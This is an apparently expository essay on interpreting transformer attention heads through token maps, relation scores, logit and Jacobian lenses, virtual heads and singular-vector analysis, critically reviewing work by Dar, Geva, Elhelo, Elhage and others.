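In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues computed token maps for GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, without starting from a particular behaviour. They listed the 50 token pairs with the largest entries in each head's map. Some heads linked parts of words, and others linked words related by gender, geography, spelling, part of speech or topic.

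The researchers chose which heads to publish by hand, so the lists show that readable heads exist but not how common they are.

They also tested whether token scores describe what happens when the model runs. On 60 film reviews, they compared the top 100 tokens for a hidden state with the top tokens for the weight vectors most active in that layer. The lists overlapped more than when the hidden state was chosen at random. The weight vectors included those that make up W_V and W_O, so the result supports reading both sides of a head in terms of tokens. It doesn't test whether a head links the right inputs to the right outputs.

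In another experiment, Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the last three layers of GPT-2 small to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then converted the weight changes into token scores. The changes in W_Q, W_K and W_V often gave words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but those in W_O did not. This may be because the fine-tuned model sends its final vector to a classifier instead of the unembedding, so fine-tuning doesn't push its heads to write in directions that correspond to words.

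If the vocabulary provides a common set of coordinates, it should also allow researchers to connect different models. The matching layers of separately trained BERT models support this idea. A harder test is to pass hidden states from one model to another, which Dar and colleagues call stitching. They took a hidden state from GPT-2 medium, converted it into token scores with that model's embedding matrix, and converted the scores into a GPT-2 small vector with the pseudo-inverse of the other embedding matrix:

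x_small = x_medium E_medium E_small⁺.

They then fed the result to the three fine-tuned layers of GPT-2 small, without any further training. Using hidden states from the upper layers of GPT-2 medium, the combined model classified about 70 per cent of reviews correctly in 3 of 11 runs with different random seeds. The other eight runs did no better than guessing, which would give 50 per cent.

The three successes suggest that the token scores carried some useful information between the models, but the eight failures make it hard to argue that the vocabulary is a reliable shared space for hidden states. The experiment also provides little evidence about individual heads, because it never uses their token maps.

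### Scoring every head for 20 relations

In December 2024, Elhelo and Geva turned these ideas into a systematic search called MAPS. Their main measure starts with a list of word pairs that share a relation, such as countries and their capitals. A head's relation score is the share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the k highest entries in the column for s:

score = (pairs with t in the top k for s) / (all pairs).

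They collected word pairs for 20 relations, including copying, translation, antonyms, past tenses and the first letter of a word. Both words had to be single tokens. They used six models: GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They set k to 10 for most models and to 25 for the two Llama models, because a larger vocabulary contains more versions of the same word. Copying had a stricter standard, with k set to 3 for Llama and 1 for the rest.

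Elhelo and Geva used the effective embedding for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, which gave better results with raw embeddings. They also used raw embeddings for heads in the first layer, which read the residual stream before the first MLP layer. To find heads that suppress a relation, they reversed the sign of the column before taking the top k.

A head counted as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15 per cent. This is a low threshold, because Pythia's tokeniser left 32 country and capital pairs, so a Pythia head needed to have the correct capital among its top ten tokens for only five countries. Even five would be unlikely by chance, though, since each top ten comes from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

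To check the threshold, they replaced each head's value-output matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and standard deviation as the real matrices in that layer. In five models, no random matrix reached 15 per cent for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices did, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads. The control is imperfect because a matrix of independent random numbers has full rank, while a real head can read from and write to only a small number of directions. Random matrices of the same rank would have been a closer comparison.

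All six models had heads that map countries to capitals, from 5 in Llama 3.1 8B to 60 in GPT-2 XL. Only Llama 3.1 70B had heads for homophones, such as "steal" and "steel", and it had two. Most of the heads that MAPS found were in the middle and upper layers.

Elhelo and Geva argue from each model's highest-scoring heads that different models encode relations to similar degrees, but this holds for only some relations. The best head for naming a word's first letter scored 0.32 in GPT-2 XL and 0.95 in Llama 3.1 70B. For capitals, the best head scored 0.98 in GPT-2 XL and 0.49 in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the Llama heads could list 25 tokens and the GPT-2 XL heads only 10.

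Many heads had more than one role. Elhelo and Geva sorted the relations into four categories, namely algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation. In GPT-2 XL, 38 per cent of the heads that implemented any relation covered more than one category, compared with 11 per cent in the Llama models. Across the six models, 20 to 36 per cent of the heads that implemented any relation suppressed at least one.

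In Llama 3.1, groups of heads share the same W_V but have separate output matrices. Heads in the same group often implemented the same relation, or one head promoted it and another suppressed it. This makes sense because heads with a shared W_V read the same information from a token.

MAPS also recovered heads that earlier studies had found by other means. In GPT-2 small, it identified all three name movers and both negative name movers. It also found 21 more name-copying heads, 6 of which Wang and colleagues had identified as backups. It missed one backup head and one negative backup head.

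The remaining 15 might have been mistakes, so Elhelo and Geva checked them with actual prompts. When they forced these heads to attend only to the name, the scores from the weights correlated at 0.94 with the scores from the heads' outputs. The heads can copy names, but they don't always attend to them. Head 8.11, for example, has a token-map score of 0.88. It copied only 23 per cent of names when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 92 per cent when the prompt gave examples of names copied after an arrow.

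### Do the scores predict what heads output?

Elhelo and Geva ran a similar comparison on every head in five of the models. They put the first word of each pair at the end of a short prompt, such as "This is a document about England". They then multiplied each head's actual output by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the second word was among the top k tokens. This gave each head a second score for each relation, which they compared with the score from its token map.

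They ran the test twice. In one version, each head could attend only to the last token. In the other, it could attend normally, so its output also depended on the rest of the prompt. Some of the correlations across heads were:

| Relation | Llama 3.1 8B, last token only | Llama 3.1 8B, normal attention | Pythia 12B, last token only | Pythia 12B, normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
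| Copying | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Word to antonym | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Work to location | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Most of the correlations are high, but this test mainly checks the input side of the token map. The score from the weights starts with a token's effective embedding, and the other score starts with the vector the head receives. Both are then computed with the same value-output matrix and unembedding. A high correlation therefore suggests that the effective embedding is a good substitute for the real vector. It doesn't show that the unembedding is the right way to interpret what the head writes, because the correlation could be high even if the head's output mattered only to a later layer.

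A few heads can also strongly affect the correlation. Only three of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads reached the threshold for copying names. If most of the others score near zero on both measures, the correlation depends largely on whether those few heads score high on both, so it provides less evidence about whether MAPS ranks the weaker heads correctly.

Some of the low correlations involve relations that no head performs well. The best Llama 3.1 8B head for linking jobs to places, such as "chef" to "kitchen", scored only 0.10. With scores this low, one or two word pairs can change a head's rank.

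The token map has no column for a word or name that the tokeniser splits into several tokens. To see whether its scores still apply to such words, Elhelo and Geva repeated the test on them in GPT-2 XL and the two Pythia models. They kept the scores from single-token pairs and compared them with the heads' outputs at each word's last token. In 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting, the correlation was higher than before or at most 0.05 lower. In the other 11, it fell by up to 0.13 but stayed at 0.63 or above.

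This is useful evidence because many country names and most unusual words are split into more than one token. It suggests that earlier layers assemble a word's meaning at its last token, in a form similar enough to that of a single-token word that the same heads can use it.

### Removing the heads

To test whether the model relies on these heads, Elhelo and Geva gave it tasks that required a particular relation, such as completing "The capital of France is". They set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of the prompt and measured accuracy. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

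In Pythia 12B, accuracy on capitals fell from 0.97 to 0.00 after they removed 75 heads, about 5 per cent of the total. With 75 random heads removed, it was 0.95. The results for Llama 3.1 70B were more mixed:

| Relation | Pythia 12B, intact | Pythia 12B, relation heads removed | Pythia 12B, random heads removed | Llama 3.1 70B, intact | Llama 3.1 70B, relation heads removed | Llama 3.1 70B, random heads removed |
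|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Noun to pronoun | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

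The Pythia results are strong evidence that the scores pick out heads the model depends on, but they don't show that each head works the way its token map suggests. Removing a head also removes everything it sends to later layers, so a head could be essential for reasons unrelated to its direct effect on the logits.

The test also removed more heads than MAPS had classified as implementing the relation. Only 31 heads in Pythia 12B reached the 15 per cent threshold for capitals. The other 44 heads removed had lower scores, so the result doesn't show whether removing the 31 alone would have been enough.

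Random heads are a fairly weak comparison because they could come from any layer, while the heads that score well are mostly in the middle and upper layers. Choosing random heads from those same layers would have ruled out the possibility that removing any 75 heads from them is harmful.

However, Elhelo and Geva checked whether the damage was specific to the relation. When they removed the capital heads from Pythia 12B, its average accuracy on two other tasks barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.90, so general damage is an unlikely explanation in that case. The damage was less specific for comparative adjectives, where accuracy on other tasks fell from 0.92 to 0.63.

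The researchers used only control tasks that shared less than 15 per cent of their heads with the relation under test. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it excludes the relations most likely to be impaired together. For example, if the same heads retrieve a country's capital and its language, a control task on languages would have shown this, but the overlap rule could have excluded that task.

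In Llama 3.1 70B, removing 154 heads had no effect on choosing pronouns, and removing 133 had little effect on naming languages. Backup heads or MLP layers may compensate for the removed heads, or the model may not use those heads for these tasks. A relation in a head's token map is therefore a reason to test whether the model depends on that head, but it doesn't show that the model does.

### Describing heads automatically

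A relation score can only find relations that someone has thought of. Elhelo and Geva therefore also looked for the tokens that each head affects most. In their row-vector notation, the saliency score of a token with embedding e is

‖e W_VO‖ / ‖e‖,

the length of what the head writes for that token divided by the length of the embedding. Dividing by ‖e‖ keeps tokens from ranking high just because their embeddings are long. It also avoids a list in which most entries come from one or two source tokens. The choice makes a large difference. In GPT-2 XL, the token pairs selected this way had almost nothing in common with the largest entries of the token map.

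For each of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, they took the 30 tokens with the highest saliency scores and listed the top five outputs for each token. They then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern or report that there was none. It described a pattern for 62 per cent of the heads.

Some of these patterns would be hard to guess in advance. Head 16.11 in Pythia 6.9B maps units of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "months", "month" to "year" and "years" to "decade". Head 15.3 in the same model maps historical figures to dates, including "Roosevelt" to the 1930s and 1940s. A head in GPT-2 XL maps science fiction words, such as "Jedi" and "starship", to other science fiction words.

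Five graduate students checked GPT-4o's descriptions for a random sample of 272 heads. In 80 per cent of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87 per cent of the disagreements, or about 17 per cent of all the sampled heads, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see. If the sample is representative, the share of heads with a pattern that people can recognise is closer to half than to 62 per cent.

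When a pattern was visible, GPT-4o usually found it and rarely described it badly. The method therefore seems useful for listing candidates, as long as someone checks them. But a description based on 30 tokens may not fit the rest of a 50,000-token vocabulary.

The saliency score also depends on how much a head writes, not on whether the output affects any logits. A token can rank high because the head writes a long vector for later layers to use. The five output tokens for that vector may then be weak evidence of what the head does, whether or not they look meaningful.

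## What does the token map miss in deep models?

The token map is exact for one route through a model, from a token's embedding through a single head to the logits. In a deep model, the vector a head reads also contains what earlier layers added, and later layers can use the vector the head writes. The input side of the map is therefore most accurate for heads in the first layer, and the output side for heads in the last. For heads in between, both sides are less accurate.

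### What a head reads after the first layer

In the tenth block of GPT-2 small, where the earliest name mover heads are, the vector at position j is a sum:

x_j = embedding + position vector + outputs of 108 earlier heads + outputs of 9 earlier MLP layers.

W_OV is linear, so apart from normalisation the head transforms each of these 119 terms separately and adds the results. C gives the result for only one of them, the embedding.

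The other terms can carry information that has little to do with the token at j. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, gives examples from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a refined version of the logit lens (explained below). The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". At the token "ook" in that word, the top readout over a range of layers was "orange". In another test, the model read a comma-separated list of animals. At the comma after the eighth animal, the readout was mostly animal names, including some not yet listed. A head that attends to this comma can pick up information about animals, but the comma's column in C is the same as in any other text.

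Grammatical information is even harder to see. When the researchers asked the model for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it gave a suitable one, but the word "adjective" appeared nowhere in the readouts. When they asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model evidently used the grammatical category both times, although the readouts included its name only when the question was about parts of speech.

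A token's own identity may still dominate what most heads do with it. The high correlations between MAPS scores and heads' actual outputs support this, since those outputs came from contextual vectors. But Elhelo and Geva used four short, neutral templates, such as "The story of" followed by the word. None of them changes what the word means, so the test doesn't show how well the map would do on a word like "bank" in a text about rivers.

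The correlations were often much lower when heads could attend normally. For copying, they fell from 0.88 to 0.45 in Pythia 6.9B and from 0.95 to 0.65 in GPT-2 XL. Elhelo and Geva suggest that a head may switch its operation depending on the context. However, W_OV is the same in every context, and the main difference between the two conditions is where the head attends. For example, a head might attend to "document" in "This is a document about England" and copy it, as its token map predicts. The head would still fail the test because it doesn't produce "England". The drop is therefore weak evidence that C is wrong, though it is a good reason to study attention alongside C.

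A researcher can avoid the input problem by running the model and computing W_U W_OV x_j for the actual vector x_j, as Wang and colleagues did for names. Applying W_U W_OV to each term of x_j separately also shows whether the head uses the embedding or something an earlier layer wrote. However, these results describe the head on particular texts, whereas C describes it in general.

### Heads that write for later heads

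An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, but the earlier head's token map shows almost nothing about why that head matters.

In the example of "Mary Smith" followed later by "Mary", the previous-token head writes a vector at "Smith" that raises the induction head's attention score for that position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the induction head can attend to 20 positions that would otherwise have equal scores, giving each a weight of 0.05. If the previous-token head's vector raises the score for "Smith" by 5, the weight on "Smith" rises to 0.89. If the induction head's own token map has an entry of 8 for copying "Smith", the induction head's contribution to the "Smith" logit rises from 0.4 to 7.1.

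The previous-token head is therefore responsible for an increase of 6.7, but none of it appears in that head's token map. The map covers only the head's direct effect at the position where it writes, which is its effect on the word after the first "Smith", while the increase comes at the second "Mary". A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model expects "Mary Smith Mary" if the map showed that the head copies "Mary", or that the head is useless if the map showed a jumble of unrelated tokens.

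Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. In Q-composition the output enters the queries, and in V-composition it enters the values. Q- and K-composition both change where the later head attends. In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues examined, K-composition with a first-layer head was often the only strong interaction between heads.

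A readable map can also mislead. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads clear space in the residual stream for later layers. These heads attend mostly to the current token, and their W_OV has large negative eigenvalues, so they may subtract information that is no longer useful. In token space, such a head could easily look like it is meant to stop the model from repeating a word.

Later MLP layers can use a head's output too. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues note that many heads interact with them. A table of the neurons that a head excites can't show the effect on the logits, because that effect also depends on the neurons' other inputs.

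### Two heads that act as one

V-composition creates what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. One head moves information from position k to position j, and a later head moves it on from j to i. The contribution of this route to the logits at i is

A²[i,j] A¹[j,k] W_U W_OV² W_OV¹ W_E e(s_k),

where the superscripts 1 and 2 mark the earlier and the later head. If the later head gives j a weight of 0.5 and the earlier head gives k a weight of 0.8, the route has a weight of 0.4. The pair has its own attention pattern, A²A¹, and its own value-output map, W_OV² W_OV¹.

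The token maps of the two heads may show nothing about what the heads do together. For example, a residual stream might have three dimensions and two tokens, "cat" at (1, 0, 0) and "dog" at (0, 1, 0), with unembeddings equal to the embeddings. The earlier head copies the first dimension into the third, and the later head copies the third into the second. The earlier head's token map is all zeros because the third dimension doesn't affect the logits. The later head's is also all zeros because no embedding uses the third dimension. But together the heads map "cat" to "dog".

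Multiplying the two token maps doesn't solve this. The product is

C² C¹ = W_U W_OV² (W_E W_U) W_OV¹ W_E,

which has the matrix G = W_E W_U in the middle. It matches the virtual head's map, up to scale, if G is a multiple of the identity, and trained models give little reason to expect that. The correct calculation multiplies the value-output maps first and converts to tokens only at the two ends.

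GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers and 380,160 triples, so it's impractical to inspect every virtual head by hand. Elhage and colleagues suspect that large models use some of them. An ordinary head can carry 64 dimensions of information, far more than it needs to pass on, say, whether a text is in the past tense. Virtual heads could carry such small amounts of information instead. They might also explain why the researchers often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two tokens back, since two one-token-back heads in sequence have the same effect.

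To measure how much virtual heads matter in total, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer attention-only model several times:

1. They ran the model normally and saved every attention pattern.
2. They ran it again with those patterns fixed. They saved each head's output but added zero to the stream in its place, so every head read bare embeddings and the logits came from the embeddings alone.
3. They ran it once more and added the saved outputs to the stream. The logits now included the direct effect of every head, but no virtual heads.

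Further runs, each using the outputs saved in the one before, add longer chains of heads. The difference in loss between consecutive runs measures how much the added chains help. Virtual heads made only a small difference in this model. The result doesn't cover Q- or K-composition, because fixing the attention patterns preserves whatever those contribute. It is also weak evidence about larger models, which have many more virtual heads and usually have MLP layers between them.

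### Do the middle layers use the unembedding's coordinates?

Path expansion holds whatever coordinates the middle layers use. But the broader claim that a head's top output tokens show what its output means to the rest of the model does depend on those coordinates. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* calls this assumption basis alignment and warns that it may fail in models whose representations rotate a lot between layers.

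GPT-Neo seems to be one of these models. In informal forum comments, Arora cited an early test in which the logit lens worked fairly well on GPT-2 but was almost useless on GPT-Neo, producing very unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. It worked slightly better on larger GPT-Neo models. Arora also mentioned reports that trained probes could recover good predictions from the middle layers of the larger ones. If those reports are right, the middle layers contain the information needed for good predictions, but the unembedding doesn't decode it properly.

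Part of the explanation may be that all GPT-Neo token embeddings appear to share a large constant vector. The average cosine between two token embeddings is 0.960 in the smallest GPT-Neo model and 0.225 in GPT-2 small. If the embeddings in that GPT-Neo model have equal lengths and are otherwise unrelated, the shared vector makes up 96 per cent of their squared length.

The shared vector, c, adds the same W_U W_OV c to every column of C. Apart from normalisation, this term acts like a bias on the values, but it can put the same few tokens at the top of every column. Subtracting the average column removes it and leaves the differences between source tokens. The logit lens decodes the whole residual stream, including c, so its failure on GPT-Neo doesn't prove that a corrected token map would also fail.

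Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to deal with coordinates that change between layers. It applies a separate linear map for each layer before the unembedding. They trained these maps to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

That objective has a drawback for studying intermediate steps. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where Marseille is, and a middle layer represents "France" but not yet "Paris". A lens trained to predict the final answer may show "Paris" anyway, because vectors that contain "France" in such prompts usually lead to that answer. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way, and that even the plain logit lens is more useful for inspecting intermediate steps. The paper proposes a competing method, and its criticism doesn't apply to using the tuned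 lens to predict the output, as it was trained to do.

### The Jacobian lens

The competing method is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when one slightly changes each input. For each layer ℓ, the researchers computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where h_ℓ,t is the stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same position or a later one. They averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. The readout for a vector h is softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)), where norm is the final normalisation. Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens. The two agree closely in the last several layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results at earlier depths where the logit lens doesn't. The researchers still found the logit lens useful in practice, though less reliable.

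Changes to h_ℓ reach the final vector through all the later heads and MLP layers, so J_ℓ includes the indirect routes that C leaves out, but only their average effect. The previous-token head's vector helps to predict "Smith" in one text and "Jones" in another, depending on which name followed "Mary". Averaging over many texts would probably spread this effect over so many tokens that it would hardly show.

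The researchers also used the lens to study heads. Each row of V_ℓ = W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the stream that stands for one token at layer ℓ. Feeding these directions through a head and comparing the results with the same directions gives a token map suited to that layer:

V_ℓ W_OV V_ℓᵀ.

If J_ℓ is the identity, this is W_U W_OV W_Uᵀ, the map that Dar and colleagues' derivation gives for models with separate embeddings. The researchers used cosines instead of the raw products. They looked for heads that map each token direction to itself and respond to these directions much more strongly than to random ones. They called the top 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers broadcast heads.

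The researchers then set the outputs of these heads to zero, and compared the results with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers:

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 readout tokens that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected middle layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changed | 5% | 2% |

In another experiment, they added a token's direction, such as the one for "lightning", to the residual stream while the model read a question about whether it noticed an implanted thought. Removing the broadcast heads lowered the rate at which the model named the added concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads didn't lower it.

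Removing these heads rarely changes the next token, but it does affect what the model does later, so measuring only next-token predictions would have underestimated their importance. The first row of the table is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers used the Jacobian lens both to choose the heads and to measure the effect of removing them. The drop in reports is better evidence because it concerns what the model said, although the added concepts were also Jacobian lens directions.

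Even when fitted to each layer, token directions account for only a small part of the residual stream. The researchers approximated stream vectors as sums of a few token directions, usually no more than 25. These sums never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions could explain. Yet the token part has a large effect on the model's output. The researchers prompted the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's vector into a token part, with only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the token part for that of another concept brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder, with both changes scaled to the same size.

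So a head that moves only what lies outside the token part could appear to move nothing in any map between tokens. Separate evidence from sparse autoencoder features suggests that much of what lies there is syntax and other low-level information, which the model still needs to write fluent text.

### Why do some layers have fewer readable heads?

Elhelo and Geva had GPT-4o describe the heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o identified a pattern in 60 to 96 per cent of heads in the middle and upper layers, and in 20 to 60 per cent in the early and last layers.

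Elhelo and Geva suggest that early layers may not yet work in the output vocabulary space, and may instead compute general-purpose features for later layers. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether the method or the heads are responsible for what the token map misses. An early head might represent something that is easy to describe in words, but in coordinates that the unembedding can't decode. Or it might do a job that no list of tokens would describe, such as marking which word came before.

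Different coordinates can't easily explain the drop in the last layers, because those layers are closest to the unembedding. A simpler explanation is that the method lists only the five tokens that a head raises most. If a head mainly suppresses tokens, its pattern would appear in the tokens it lowers most, and the top five might look random. Elhelo and Geva acknowledge that including suppression could improve coverage. Late heads also read the vectors that differ most from the effective embedding, which may also contribute to the drop. Repeating the analysis with the five lowest outputs would take little extra work and show how much of the drop is due to suppression.

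The Jacobian lens also has trouble with early layers, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. The researchers say the lens may fail at these depths, or the early stream may contain nothing the model is ready to put into words. The token directions in these layers also collapse into a small part of the stream, which makes tokens harder to tell apart.

To get evidence that didn't rely on the lens, they added a blend of two countries' embeddings to the end of text such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and varied the proportions. In early layers, the stream vector changed smoothly with the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, it stayed close to the vector for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The lens readouts become meaningful at about the same depth, so that change is probably real and not just a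 product of the lens. But the experiment doesn't show what heads in earlier layers do, and it used a different model from the ones Elhelo and Geva studied.

### What no single token stands for

Every map in this section so far, including the corrected ones, uses single tokens as labels. This limits which relations MAPS can test. For example, its list of English words with French translations was long enough to use only for the Llama 3.1 models.

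Elhelo and Geva tested words with several tokens only on the input side, and their target words were still single tokens. If a head retrieves a capital whose name takes three tokens, its column in C can at best show the first token. That token may begin dozens of other words, so a person would not recognise the answer and a relation score would not count it as correct.

Elhelo and Geva mention a related problem with idioms. The meaning of "kick the bucket" belongs to none of its tokens, so the token map has no column for it. A head could still read that meaning from the vector at "bucket" if earlier layers had put it there.

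Heads can also move information about position instead of tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that models with position vectors in the stream can form induction heads in a second way. At the second "Mary", an earlier head can copy the position vector of the first "Mary", and a later head can use it to attend one place further on, to "Smith". Because the earlier head copies a position, its token map might be empty. Most recent models use rotary position embeddings, which apply position directly to the queries and keys, so their streams don't start with position vectors to copy.

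Although positions don't have their own tokens, token readouts can sometimes show positional information as words. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to silently count the characters in each line of a text, the Jacobian lens showed "forty" at the end of a 40-character line, with "39" and "41" among the other readouts.

C also leaves out the bias terms. The value bias doesn't affect comparisons between source tokens, but it can change which output tokens score highest. If the bias raises "the" by 5 and the column for "France" has 3 for "Paris" and 0 for "the", the head's output favours "the". Elhelo and Geva included the value bias when they measured heads' outputs but not when they computed scores from the weights. The two still correlated strongly for most relations, so the omission probably matters little for those relations.

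### An empty map and an idle head

If a head's token map shows no pattern, the head may still be important to the model. A quick first check is the length of the vector it writes on real text. Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, because heads often rest on a position with a very short value vector when they find nothing relevant. A head that always writes close to nothing is a good candidate for being idle. If the vector is long, experiments on the running model can show where its effect goes:

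| What the researcher replaces | What the change in output measures |
|---|---|
| The head's whole output | Its total effect |
| Only its direct contribution to the logits | The kind of effect that C describes |
| Only what one later head or MLP layer reads from it | Its effect through that reader |

A head's output can be replaced with zero, its average or its output on a different text. If replacing the whole output does a lot of damage but replacing only its direct contribution to the logits does almost none, the head works through later layers, and its token map is the wrong place to look for its function. A previous-token head should show this pattern. Replacing only the part of its output that the induction heads' keys read should do most of the same damage, which would identify the keys as the main route for its effect.

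A large model has too many connections between components to test each one this way. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes a shortcut called edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a connection from two runs of the model and one calculation of gradients:

effect ≈ (head's output on the original text − its output on an altered text) · (gradient of the result with respect to the reader's input).

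The altered text removes the clue needed for the prediction, for example by replacing the first "Mary" with another name. The estimate assumes that the result changes linearly, a poor assumption for attention. In the earlier example, removing the previous-token head's vector lowers the logit of "Smith" by 6.7, but the gradient in the original run predicts a drop of only 4.0. The softmax is already close to its maximum there, so a small change in the score has little effect. Averaging the gradient over a series of steps between the two texts reduces this error but takes more computation. The survey recommends confirming the highest-ranked connections by replacing them.

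If replacing a head's whole output changes nothing, backup heads may have compensated, or the texts may not have contained the patterns the head responds to. Elhage and colleagues' induction heads, for example, attend to the first token and do nothing when the current token hasn't appeared before. A removal test on short texts without repeated words would therefore miss their function.

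## What can be learned by analysing the map in the residual stream?

A previous-token head matters because an induction head reads its output, but the previous-token head's token map doesn't show this connection. Experiments on the running model can trace the connection, and the weights also contain evidence of it. From the weights, a researcher can work out which directions of the residual stream a head reads, which it writes to, and whether a later head reads the directions it writes to, without converting anything into tokens.

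### Read directions and write directions

In GPT-2 small, the SVD of a value-output map is

W_OV = σ_1 a_1 b_1ᵀ + σ_2 a_2 b_2ᵀ + … + σ_64 a_64 b_64ᵀ.

Each b_k is a read direction, a_k is the write direction paired with it, and σ_k is the strength of the pair. The vectors all have length 1. The read directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the write directions, but a read direction can make any angle with a write direction. When the head attends to a vector x, it writes

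W_OV x = Σ_k σ_k (b_k · x) a_k.

Each pair therefore transmits a single number. If σ_1 is 3, the first pair writes 6 a_1 when x has a component of 2 along b_1, and −6 a_1 when that component is −2.

By convention, the strongest pair comes first. If the first two pairs had strengths of 10 and 5, and the other 62 had strengths of 0.5 each, the first two would account for 89 per cent of the sum of the squared entries of W_OV. A researcher could then describe most of the matrix with those two pairs of directions.

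If a_k is close to b_k, the head passes that direction on with the same sign, and if a_k is close to −b_k, the head reverses it. Otherwise, the head reads one kind of information and writes another.

Flipping the signs of both a_k and b_k doesn't change what the pair computes, so the sign of either vector alone means nothing. Positive and negative values of b_k · x can still correspond to separate roles. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes the same point about the one-dimensional pieces into which it splits a model's weights.

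### Naming directions with tokens

One way to label a write direction a_k is to multiply it by the unembedding, which gives a score for every token, W_U a_k. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits this method to Millidge and Black (2022). The read direction b_k can be labelled in the same way with W_Eᵀ b_k, which measures how strongly each token's embedding activates the pair.

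The researcher never has to compute the token map, although the lists contain all of it:

C = Σ_k σ_k (W_U a_k)(W_Eᵀ b_k)ᵀ.

For one head in GPT-2 small, the 64 pairs of lists have about 6.4 million entries, compared with 2.5 billion in C. The sum over these pairs isn't the SVD of C, because the lists generally aren't at right angles to each other, even though the directions are. Like the logit lens, the labels work poorly for directions that barely affect the unembedding's output.

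A write list alone doesn't show whether a head promotes or suppresses the tokens in it, because the SVD may return either a_k or −a_k. One has to compare it with the read list. If "Paris" and "Rome" are near the top of both lists, the singular vector pair promotes these words when the head attends to them. If they are at the top of one list and the bottom of the other, it suppresses them.

A head's read and write directions are also easy to confuse, because the left and right singular vectors swap roles when activations are treated as row vectors instead of column vectors. Campregher and colleagues write the map as W_O W_V, which is the column-vector form, but they unembed its right singular vectors. Those are the write directions only under the row-vector convention, which TransformerLens uses.

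Campregher and colleagues used these lists in a study of prompts that contradict what a model has learned. One prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and then asks for the country's official language. Earlier studies had found heads that help the model give the true answer, including the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10. Increasing these heads' attention to the false answer made the model give the true answer more often, up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of true answers was highest when the researchers multiplied the attention by ten, and almost as high when they multiplied it by five.

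These heads could be detecting false statements or suppressing any answer that the prompt contains. Campregher and colleagues tested this with prompts that stated the true answer, and found that strengthening the heads suppressed that answer too. The heads therefore don't seem to distinguish truth from falsehood, which agrees with the account of head 10.7 in *Copy Suppression*.

The lists are more useful for finding out which subjects a head deals with. Campregher and colleagues report that a head identified by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick affected answers about capital cities but worked poorly on a wider range of topics. Its singular vectors were mostly about geography, which would explain the poor results. Campregher and colleagues also found that the effect of such heads varied by subject, and varied more in Pythia 6.9B than in the smaller GPT-2. The two models differ in much more than size,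 so this is weak evidence that size alone makes heads specialise.

### Do two heads communicate?

Suppose head 1 is in an earlier layer than head 2. If head 2 picks up head 1's output through its values, the product W_OV² W_OV¹ describes the two steps together (this is the map of a virtual head). Elhage and colleagues measure the strength of the connection with a composition score:

‖W_OV² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_OV²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖),

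where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. For a connection through head 2's keys, W_QK² replaces W_OV², and for one through its queries, the transpose of W_QK² does.

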